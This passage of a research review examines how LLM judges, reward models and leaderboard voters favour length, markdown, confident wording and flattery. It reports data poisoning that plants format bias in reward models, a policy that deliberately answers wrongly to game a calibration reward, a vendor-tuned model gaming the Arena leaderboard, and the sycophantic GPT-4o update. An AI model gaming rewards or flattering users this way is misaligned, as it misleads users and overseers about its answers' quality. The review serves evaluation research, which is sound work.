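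The experiment included a rival method by Huang and colleagues, which estimates how reward rises with length across a whole data set and subtracts that trend. When answers to all the AlpacaEval prompts were pooled, the method cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the correlation after correction was 0.12, slightly worse than with no correction. A request for an essay gets longer answers than a request for a date, and if essays also score higher, length and reward will be correlated in the pooled data even when no grader favours the longer of two essays. Best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, so removing the pooled trend is the wrong correction for it.

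### Two audits of the same judges

Two large 2026 audits of LLM judges seem to contradict each other. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports that verbosity bias is close to zero in all 21 judges tested. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports that some judges strongly prefer longer answers and another slightly prefers shorter ones.

| | Norman and colleagues | Soumik |
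|---|---|---|
| Judges | 21, up to the leading models of spring 2026 | 5, mostly from 2024 and 2025 |
| Pairs | 2,391 pairs of ordinary answers from MT-Bench | 50 pairs of a short answer and an expanded version |
| Measure | Correlation between the difference in length and the verdict | Share of verdicts for the longer answer minus share for the shorter |
| Reasoning before the verdict | Switched off or kept to a minimum | Brief, with separate runs that required step-by-step analysis |
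| Result | 0.0004 to 0.0103 | −0.12 to +0.44 |

Progress in the models doesn't explain the gap, because Norman and colleagues tested all five of Soumik's judges:

| Judge | Correlation (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for longer (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

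The judges rank differently on the two measures. Claude Sonnet 4 has the highest correlation of the five but leaned furthest towards shorter answers.

Much of the difference probably comes from the pairs of answers being compared. Two ordinary answers to an MT-Bench question usually differ in accuracy and relevance, and most verdicts depend on those differences. In Soumik's pairs, the expanded answer was supposed to add elaboration but no new facts, so even a weak preference for length can determine the verdict.

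A correlation can also hide a bias. If the shorter answer is better in 550 of 1,000 pairs, an unbiased judge would choose the longer answer in 450. A judge that gives length a small bonus might choose it in 500, and its verdicts would show no relation to length. Norman and colleagues write that their measure follows Dubois and colleagues, but the AlpacaEval regression has separate terms for the model and the instruction, which a plain correlation lacks.

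Even so, correlations this close to zero are surprising on MT-Bench. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) analyzed the same benchmark and found that answer length correlated strongly with win rate, for both human annotators and the LLM judge. Win rates average over many answers, so they show such a pattern more clearly than single verdicts do. But the judges in the 2026 audit agreed with the human verdict on 79% to 85% of the pairs where people had a preference. If people's choices correlate with length, judges that usually make the same choices should show some of the same correlation.

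With 2,391 pairs, chance would typically move a correlation by about 0.02 even if length had no effect on a judge's verdicts, and all 21 values are smaller than that. The calculation may have cancelled part of the effect. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and if the length difference kept its original sign while the verdict followed the order on screen, the two halves would offset each other. This is only a guess, but the near-zero results need a check on padded pairs before anyone relies on them. Norman and colleagues warn against concluding that verbosity bias is solved, since they used a single rubric. They still recommend no longer making it a priority when validating judges, which seems premature.

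Soumik's audit has the opposite weakness. Its design is sensitive, but it has very little data. A score of +0.44 means the longer answer won 22 more of the 50 pairs than the shorter one, and −0.12 means it won 6 fewer. The margin of error with 50 pairs can be as wide as ±0.28. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore clearly favoured longer answers, while the results for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are compatible with no bias.

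Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the judges, wrote the pairs, and in 16 of the 50 its "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik corrected for this by counting which answer was longer. An earlier analysis that went by the answers' positions had suggested that all five judges preferred conciseness. The original answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178, and many readers might reasonably want more than 64 words. No people rated these pairs, so the study doesn't show how far the judges' preference differs from a reader's. The people Bharadwaj and colleagues asked about length usually chose the shorter version.

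Soumik used another 25 pairs to test whether the judges could recognise useful length. Each pair compared a full answer (485 words on average) with the same answer cut off at about 40% of its length. All five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Llama and the two Gemini models therefore rewarded both completeness and padding, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 mostly rewarded completeness.

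That distinction depended on the prompt. When Soumik required step-by-step analysis before the verdict, GPT-4o went from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude Sonnet 4 from −0.12 to +0.06. When the prompt also included a scoring rubric and showed each pair in both orders, GPT-4o reached +0.28, Claude Sonnet 4 reached +0.14, and Llama rose to +0.56. Soumik suggests that more elaborate prompts may lead a judge to see the longer answer as more thorough. Norman and colleagues suppressed reasoning where they could, so their results may not apply to judges that reason at length.

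The combined prompt also raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench more than any other prompt did, from 58.0% to 69.5%. Most of that gain came from the judge calling far fewer ties. But people tend to choose longer answers on MT-Bench, so a judge that starts to favour length may agree with them more often for that reason alone.

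## How much do markdown and an upbeat tone gain?

Voters on the Arena leaderboard also tend to prefer longer answers and answers that use markdown, the simple markup that produces headers, bold text and bulleted lists. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, tried to separate these preferences from the rest of a model's rating. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* begins with the questions of why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and why Claude ranked lower than many users' experience suggested.

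### Giving length a rating of its own

Arena counts only the votes that visitors cast before they learn which models wrote the two answers. LMSYS turns these votes into ratings by fitting a regression that gives each model a single score. Each comparison, or battle, becomes a row of data with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others. The fitted scores are those that best predict which model won each battle under the Bradley-Terry formula.

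Style control adds four columns to this table: the length of the answers in tokens, and their numbers of headers, bold passages and list items. Each column holds a relative difference:

style difference = (left − right) / (left + right)

An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gives 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives only 0.02, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. LMSYS rescales these differences to make the features comparable and then fits:

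P(left wins) = sigmoid(score left − score right + sum of γ × style difference)

Each γ is in effect the rating of a style feature, such as length. If the longer answer wins more often than the two models' scores predict, the γ for length goes up. The regression can separate a model's strength from the effect of length because the same model writes more than its opponent in some battles and less in others.

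LMSYS's γ for length was 0.249. Suppose two models are equally good, but one always writes one unit more than the other. It will win about 56% of their battles. Without the length column, the regression would rate it 0.249 points higher, and with the column it rates them equally. (Length-controlled AlpacaEval works in a similar way, but estimates a separate length effect for each chatbot.)

The ranking changed noticeably. LMSYS gave models the same rank when their scores were too close to separate, which is why so many start at 6.

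| Model | Rank before | Length control only | Markdown control only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and the two Claude models rose. LMSYS says Llama 3.1 405B also rose substantially, but its overall rank stayed at 6. On the harder prompts, it rose from 4 to 3, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2 to a tie for first.

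Controlling for markdown raised Claude 3 Opus eight places, while controlling for length raised it only two. Each control changes a model's score by the feature's γ multiplied by how unusual the model's use of that feature is, so even a feature with a small γ can matter for a model that hardly uses it. Opus presumably used less markdown than its rivals.

### Emoji and enthusiasm

In April 2025 the Arena team also began measuring tone, after noticing that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues counted emoji and had Gemini 2.0 Flash rate the chatbot's tone in each conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic, excited or cheerful, and "neutral" meant calm and factual.

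| Feature | Length control only (2024) | Markdown control only (2024) | Both (2024) | With emoji and tone (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.267 | – | 0.249 | 0.2381 |
| Headers | – | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.0290 |
| Lists | – | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.0201 |
| Bold | – | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.0135 |
| Emoji | – | – | – | −0.0039 |
| Very positive tone | – | – | – | 0.0285 |
| Positive tone | – | – | – | 0.0146 |
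| Neutral tone | – | – | – | −0.0258 |
| Negative tone | – | – | – | −0.0428 |
| Very negative tone | – | – | – | −0.0034 |

Emoji made almost no difference once the regression included tone. Voters rewarded enthusiasm, and when the ranking controlled for tone, models known for enthusiasm, such as Grok-3, fell, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

Tone looks far more powerful in the raw win rates than in the regression. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. In the regression, the gap between the two tones is only 0.054, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to about 51%, or perhaps a few points more, depending on how the team scaled the labels. So most of the raw advantage must come from something else that goes with an upbeat tone, such as a stronger model or a longer answer.

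Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% to 46%. Chen and colleagues suggest that in these cases the user asks for an insult ("Roast me") and prefers the model that gives one.

### Why length outweighs the rest

The length coefficient is about eight times the largest markdown coefficient, partly because length and markdown overlap. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so when LMSYS left length out of the regression, the list coefficient included some of the effect of length and reached 0.111. Adding length cut it to 0.031. The length coefficient barely changed when LMSYS included the markdown features.

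The way LMSYS measures markdown may shrink its coefficients further. If one answer has a single bullet point and the other has none, the formula gives (1 − 0) / (1 + 0) = 1. Twenty bullet points against none also give 1. The regression can't distinguish light formatting from heavy formatting in these comparisons, so it probably underestimates how much voters value formatting.

The regression also doesn't control for accuracy or completeness, so wherever these vary with length, the length coefficient includes their effect. LMSYS gives the example of a step-by-step explanation for a reasoning question, which makes an answer both longer and better.

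A different measure puts structure level with length. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had a language model mark which of two Arena answers showed more of a trait, and then checked how well those marks matched the votes. Their measure of strength runs from −1 to 1:

strength = agreement beyond chance × share of pairs in which the trait differs

More structured formatting scored 0.17, greater verbosity 0.16 and greater factual correctness 0.11. A trait that seldom differs between two answers scores low, however much it matters when it does differ, so these figures don't show that voters care more about layout than truth. But they do suggest that the tiny markdown coefficients understate the appeal of a well-organised answer. Findeis and colleagues tested each trait separately, so some of the 0.17 for structure is due to length.

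Style still decides only a modest share of votes. Liu (2026) tried to predict the winners of 98,000 Arena battles from eleven surface features, without using the meaning of the text. Given one random win and one random loss, the resulting formula ranked the win higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It reduced the prediction error by only 4.4%. In battles between models of similar strength, the ranking accuracy fell to 58.5%, and the weight on word count dropped by three-quarters. Much of the raw link between length and winning therefore seems to come from stronger models writing more.

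Liu concludes that formatting decides the winner when two models are evenly matched, since knowing which models were competing predicted those battles even less well (53%). That comparison is weaker than it looks, because Liu had picked battles between models with similar win rates, so their identities were bound to be of little help.

### Llama 4 Maverick

A model tuned for voters can gain much more than these averages suggest. On 5 April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* introduced Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta's head of generative AI promoted it with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", in a post that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, that score was above GPT-4o's and just below Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Testers soon found that the leaderboard model, labelled "optimized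 for conversationality", was not the one Meta had released.

In a statement that Willison (2025) posted on 8 April, LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to add the public version and tightened its policies. AiNews reported that the public version then scored below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

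Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the release, later told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

The gap between the two versions shows how much customisation can gain with voters, though it doesn't show which changes were responsible. Findeis and colleagues mention complaints about the experimental version's verbose, emoji-heavy style, and it was one of the models that dropped when Chen and colleagues controlled for style and tone. Voters preferred it, but we can't tell from their votes whether it was also a better conversation partner, because its style may have swayed them.

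### What a corrected ranking leaves unchanged

Arena still uses style control in 2026, but not on every leaderboard. In August 2025, Arena returned the leaderboard for search-based answers to the ordinary formula because style affected those votes differently, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. This implies the text ranking is style-controlled by default. Chen and colleagues had planned to extend the tone control to every category, but the changelog has no entry for that change between July 2025 and October 2026.

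Arena has used the same technique for other biases. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles partway through. These voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a column to the regression for each bias. Its leaderboard for agents, launched in June 2026, also relies on signals other than votes, such as whether users download the files a model makes.

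A second leaderboard built on votes shows that the style coefficients can be a misleading guide to what people want. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), users compare two answers in the middle of a conversation. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, though few people would take this as evidence that a chatbot should be slower. Scale AI suspects that users associate the wait with careful thought, but allows that some unmeasured factor could explain the pattern.

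The same doubt applies to headers and lists. Some formatting helps readers find what they need, and some only makes an answer look thorough. Both kinds win votes, and the regression removes credit for both. On Scale AI's site, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often answered in plain text where other models used markdown, and controlling for markdown alone lifted o3 from 9th to 5th. If readers found the plain text harder to use, that correction raised o3 too far.

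In 2024 LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials. Showing voters the same answer with and without bullet points would measure how many votes the bullet points win. A different test, such as how well people understand and remember the answer, would be needed to show whether the bullet points make it better.

Style control also leaves developers with reasons to please voters. It reduces the reward only for the features it counts, which don't include compliments or neat tables. It adjusts the scores calculated from the votes but leaves the votes unchanged. Arena shares voting data with researchers and conversation data with model developers, and a reward model trained on the votes would learn the voters' full preference for long, formatted answers.

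### A few hundred pairs are enough

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) measured format bias in reward models and LLM judges. They removed a feature from answers that contained it and had each grader compare the two versions, using 200 pairs per feature. An unbiased grader should choose the formatted version about half the time.

| Grader | Bold | Lists | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
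| GPT-4 Turbo (LLM judge) | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic (judge trained on comparisons) | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| ArmoRM (reward model that scores several qualities) | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX (reward model) | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias (FsfairX after further training) | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |

The last two rows show the effect of training on comparisons meant to reduce several biases, though not format bias in particular. OffsetBias is FsfairX after this training, which reduced its preference for bold text but increased its preference for lists.

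Zhang and colleagues also report that GPT-4 usually favours formatting more strongly than people do, but they compare votes on different sets of answers, which could exaggerate the gap. Findeis and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing how people and GPT-4 Turbo judged the same answers. GPT-4 Turbo favoured structured formatting only slightly more than non-experts did. The strength of its preference was 0.29, compared with 0.25 and 0.26 for two groups of non-expert raters and 0.22 and 0.23 for two groups of experts.

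Very little data is needed to create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues removed every comparison containing a list from a training set and trained a reward model on the rest. It chose the version with a list 51% of the time. They then added comparisons in which the answer with a list always won. When these made up 0.14% of the data, about a hundred pairs at most, the figure rose to 71.5%. At 0.7%, it was 77.5%. For bold text, 0.7% raised the figure from 57.5% to 88%.

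So few pairs were enough because nothing else in the training set contradicted them. In an ordinary collection, answers with lists lose many comparisons as well as win many, so a hundred one-sided pairs would matter much less. Rare features are easier to skew. Bold text appears in only about 2% of the answers in one widely used collection of 700,000 comparisons, so a small batch of one-sided examples could easily determine how a reward model scores it.

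Policies trained against the biased reward models used more of the favoured formatting. The increase was larger when the policy kept writing new answers for the reward model to score than when it learned from a single batch written at the start. With a single batch, 60,000 training examples produced about as much extra formatting as 20,000. New answers seem to matter more than more data, probably because each round starts from a policy that already uses more lists and bold text. One policy used more lists and bold text even when trained against the reward model with no planted bias.

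Deleting the formatted examples removed 57% of the team's data and lowered accuracy on the harder chat questions in RewardBench from 71.4% to 64.4%. A better method trains the reward model to produce two scores, one for quality and one for format, and penalises any correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting. This reduced the preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little change in accuracy. But the team had removed from the test all pairs in which only one answer used the formatting, so the test couldn't show whether the reward model still recognised a useful list.

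### Judges that resist padding but like markdown

LLM judges show a similar preference. Soumik gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose, and subtracted the share of verdicts for plain prose from the share for markdown. The results were +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Without ties, +0.76 would mean that markdown won 88% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter answers in the same audit, so a judge that doesn't reward padding can still be strongly biased towards formatting.

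Two people who judged 30 of these pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. Soumik takes this as confirmation that the judges prefer markdown out of bias and not because it is easier to read. With only 30 pairs, the human figure could be off by about 18 percentage points, so the evidence of bias is good for the judges near 97% and weak for those near 73%. The raters in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues liked lists nearly as much as the reward models did, which is another reason not to treat 57% as the right answer.

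Soumik recommends converting all answers to the same format before a judge sees them, or telling the judge to ignore formatting. Requiring step-by-step analysis helped somewhat, lowering Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from +0.76 to +0.60 and Claude Sonnet 4's from +0.68 to +0.49. With the combined prompt, which adds a scoring rubric and shows each pair in both orders, Claude Sonnet 4's score rose to +0.73.

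## Why do confident answers score higher than hedged ones?

A hedge is a phrase such as "I think" or "probably" that makes a statement less certain without changing what it claims. A model can also rate its own certainty, for example as 8 out of 10, which researchers call verbalised confidence. The model is calibrated if its ratings match its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it rates 8 are correct. Readers who can't check an answer need this information, but a model will learn to leave it out if its grader penalises it.

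Fein and colleagues propose a standard. A grader that can tell correct answers from wrong ones should score four versions of an answer in this order:

correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

A hedge makes a correct answer a little less useful and a wrong one less harmful. A grader that ignored hedges would still meet the standard, though it would score the hedged and confident versions equally whether the answer was correct or wrong. But to train a policy to be calibrated, the grader has to reward confidence when the answer is correct and penalise it when the answer is wrong.

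### Raters miss more errors in assertive text

A confident tone makes errors harder for human raters to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or "cautious, defensive and uncertain". Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

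The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers written without any instruction about tone, probably because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers reported more errors in the cautious answers.

Separate groups of crowdworkers rated answers for assertiveness and for overall quality, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. Better answers may simply sound surer, so this doesn't establish that assertiveness itself raises scores. The error counts are stronger evidence, although the checkers knew what the study was about. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models at the same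 quality rating. This is weak evidence, from only one model, that training on ratings raises assertiveness.

### A random confidence score changes the reward

Reward models also prefer confident answers. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took answers from RewardBench and added a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of an answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even for answers that the benchmark lists as the worse of a pair. This preference is a bias, because a random score contains no information about quality.

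Models that have been through preference training tend to express the confidence that graders reward. On common-sense questions, two such models rated their certainty mostly near the top of the scale, while earlier versions of the same models used more of the range.

Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they trained the reward model further so that a high confidence score raises the reward of the better answer in a pair and lowers that of the worse one. The second leaves the reward model alone. It deletes the confidence statement, scores the bare answer, and then adjusts the result:

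reward = score + 2 × (score − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Suppose the running average is 1. An answer that scores 2 gets a reward of 2.8 if the policy states 90% confidence and 1.2 if it states 10%. An answer that scores 0 gets −0.8 at 90% confidence and 0.8 at 10%, so the policy gets a higher reward for stating low confidence in a below-average answer.

Both remedies improved calibration. With the first, a Llama 3 model's expected calibration error on GSM8K (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) was 6.4 percentage points lower than after ordinary training, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher. A model that also had to state its confidence during training, but was scored by the uncorrected reward model, was less well calibrated. This suggests that the biased reward caused at least part of the miscalibration.

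Both remedies use the reward model's preferences, or the original labels, as a stand-in for correctness instead of an answer key. A wrong answer that the reward model scores highly would therefore score even higher if it were worded with certainty.

### How much does a hedge cost?

Fein and colleagues tested the five reward models from their length experiment on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The direct version of each answer began "The answer is", and the hedged version began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The table gives simple averages over the four sets.

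| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer | Hedged correct answer beats direct wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 points |

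By the proposed standard, the first two columns should be above 50%, and close to 100% for a grader that knows the answers. On average, all five reward models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. The only exception on an individual set was the AllenAI model, which preferred the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time on PlausibleQA, whose wrong options are chosen to be believable.

Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. It fell least for the DeBERTa model, but only because that model was near chance from the start. Three of the five models scored a wrong answer above a correct one more often than not when the correct answer contained a few words of doubt.

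On the mathematics questions, the four newer reward models scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged one at least 99% of the time, including on questions they had got wrong themselves. Penalizing hedging might be reasonable when a reward model has high confidence in the answer, but these models did so almost regardless of whether they got the question right.

The correction that Fein and colleagues used for length, which removes one direction from the reward model's activations, also worked well for hedging. It reduced the loss of accuracy to less than 2 points in the four newer models, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. In most cases the corrected models still preferred direct answers on questions they got right, and they leaned towards hedged answers on many of those they got wrong. On RewardBench 2, GPT-5.1 rated the answers that the corrected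 models newly preferred as more uncertain. This confirms that the correction transfers to ordinary answers, but not that their uncertainty was justified.

### When correction harms calibration

In a second test, Fein and colleagues used labels in place of hedges. They added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the correct answer and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. They then calculated how strongly the preferred label correlated with whether the reward model had originally picked the right answer.

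They removed the directions for the three labels at different strengths. A strength of 0.5 removes half of each direction, 1 removes all of it, and 1.5 overshoots and reverses it.

| Reward model | No correction | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
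| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

Complete removal doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half for the two Llama-based models, which had been the best calibrated. In those models, the preference for "high" seems to mix a bias with real information about which answers are right, so removing the bias also removes the information. Half strength was safer, but a developer would need questions with known answers to find the right setting for each model. The test labeled only correct answers, so it doesn't show whether a reward model would prefer "low" on a wrong one.

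### Judges that have the answer in front of them

If graders reward confidence only because checking is hard, the bias should disappear once they have the correct answer, and for people it nearly does. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave human judges a reference answer and asked whether a model's answer was correct. The judges assessed 87.3% of plain answers correctly and 87.0% of hedged ones.

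LLM judges with the same help did much worse. When GPT-4 had answered a factual question correctly, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of the plain answers but only 73.7% of the hedged ones. Llama 3 8B, a small model, fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, while Llama 3 70B lost only 3 points and GPT-4 Turbo gained 2. Some of the hedges were strong, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", and a judge might read that as declining to answer. GPT-4o was also better at rejecting wrong answers when they were hedged, as expected if hedging makes it stricter.

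GPT-4 Turbo's resistance did not carry over to comparisons between two answers. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was plain, its accuracy fell from 92.9% to 86.3%, and GPT-4o's fell from 93.3% to 88.3%. Adding emphatic phrases such as "very confidently" to the correct answer also lowered accuracy by a few points. These judges most favored plain statements that expressed neither confidence nor doubt.

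Hedging can lower a model's score enough to reverse a ranking. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. With hedges added to its answers, GPT-4o won 22.8%.

Newer judges are less swayed by confident wording. For their benchmark, Zhou and colleagues made the worse answer more assertive and the better one less so. This reversed 5.9% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts, 9.0% of Kimi K2's and 11.6% of DeepSeek-R1's, compared with 35.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 68.4% for Prometheus, a model fine-tuned for judging.

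Skywork-Llama-8B had a rate of only 6.3%, although it dropped 27 points when a hedge was added in the test by Fein and colleagues. The two results are compatible, because a hedge makes up most of a one-line answer but only a small part of a long one. Zhou and colleagues also discarded pairs if Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer agreed with the original human preference. If Gemini favours assertive answers too, that filter would have removed some of the most revealing pairs.

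### Invented references

Citing a source can also make an answer sound authoritative. Zhou and colleagues added fake references to the worse answers, which reversed 3.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts and 62.5% of Prometheus's. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) added invented citations to the worse answer and, in a separate test, to the better one. Most of their graders were typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text.

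These models became less likely to choose an answer when it had the citation. A typical model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer and fell to 41% when it was on the better one. A citation on the better answer also biased the LLM judges from 2026, which reacted to citations at least as strongly as two judges from 2024. A benchmark that adds fake references only to worse answers would miss this bias, because a judge that penalizes references would look unbiased or even unusually accurate.

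Some of these citations were implausible, so distrust may be the right response. Lukassen and colleagues point out that only a test with real sources could show whether it is. They also found that the better-calibrated decision models were no less biased, and that adding a citation to the better answer overturned even verdicts the models had been sure of.

No study has shown any generation of grader to be free of the preference for confident answers. Human judges with a reference answer came closest, on a sample of 100 factual answers. The lowest rates among LLM judges may be partly noise, since the 2026 judges changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts on open-ended questions when Lukassen and colleagues sent the same prompt twice. Those tests didn't include hedging, so we don't yet know how the latest judges treat it.

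### A rubric that forbids hedging

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, warns that its own grading rubrics "may favor responses that appear confident and assertive", even on ambiguous or subjective questions. The report explains that the rubrics prohibit disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and reward a single decisive answer when a user asks for a recommendation. As a result, the model may sometimes overstate its certainty.

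The same rubrics ban compliments to the user and sentences explaining why the answer is good. Moonshot AI seems to have wanted answers without any commentary on themselves, and a ban that broad covers honest doubt as well as self-praise. The technical report doesn't measure how much more confident the model became.

Other developers write the opposite instruction into the judge's prompt. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) tells its judge not to reward length, headings, polish or "confident wording" for their own sake. This may help, but a judge that follows the instruction could still penalise doubt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* found that changes to the prompt reduced the bias but did not remove it.

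### Why length got more attention

Length bias was easier to correct than the bias toward confident answers. A program can count words, and a leaderboard can then adjust for length without knowing whether any answer is correct. Hedges are harder to count because they come in many wordings, and how a grader should treat one depends on whether the answer is right, which nobody can look up for most open-ended requests.

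Penalising hedges can also look like good judgement. According to *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), the certainty models express often doesn't match their internal confidence. If a model hedges as often when it is right as when it is wrong, readers learn nothing from its hedges, and a grader loses little by marking them down. But training a policy against that grader doesn't reward it for learning to hedge when it is likely to be wrong.

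Where an answer key exists, developers can reward calibration directly, though policies can exploit that reward too. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that a policy may answer wrongly on purpose so that its stated confidence is accurate. A simple reward illustrates the problem:

reward = correct + λ × (1 − (confidence − correct)²)

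"Correct" is 1 or 0, and λ is the weight on calibration. Suppose λ is 2 and the policy has a 30% chance of getting a question right. If it gives its best answer and states 30% confidence, it scores 1.88 on average. If it deliberately gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and states 0%, it scores 2. With λ at 1, the best answer scores higher, at 1.09 on average against 1 for the deliberate error. The paper gives general conditions for rewards that policies can't exploit like this, but these rewards still depend on knowing which answers are correct.

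## Do graders reward flattery and agreement?

A grader that can't check an answer may reward whatever the user seems to want to hear. Sycophancy means agreeing with or praising the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. A sycophantic model may endorse a false belief the user has stated, withdraw a correct answer when the user objects, or take the user's side in a quarrel.

Researchers can use an answer key to catch a model agreeing with a false claim or abandoning a correct answer. Praise is harder to assess, and a model can praise users while disagreeing with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you", which flatters the user by contradicting them.

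### Early evidence from human raters

Ethan Perez and colleagues documented sycophancy in language models in 2022. Shapira and colleagues list the 2022 work among several studies in which sycophancy tended to grow with model size and often grew after training on human preferences, which is meant to make a model behave better.

In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed a collection of human comparisons from Anthropic and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). Shapira and colleagues add that this preference held after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Sharma's team also found that optimising against reward models sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement.

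Shapira and colleagues regard the early evidence as mostly observational. It showed that sycophancy rose after preference training, but didn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the optimisation algorithm.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

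OpenAI soon published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, and says OpenAI already used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape its models. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update added a reward based on those ratings. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way.

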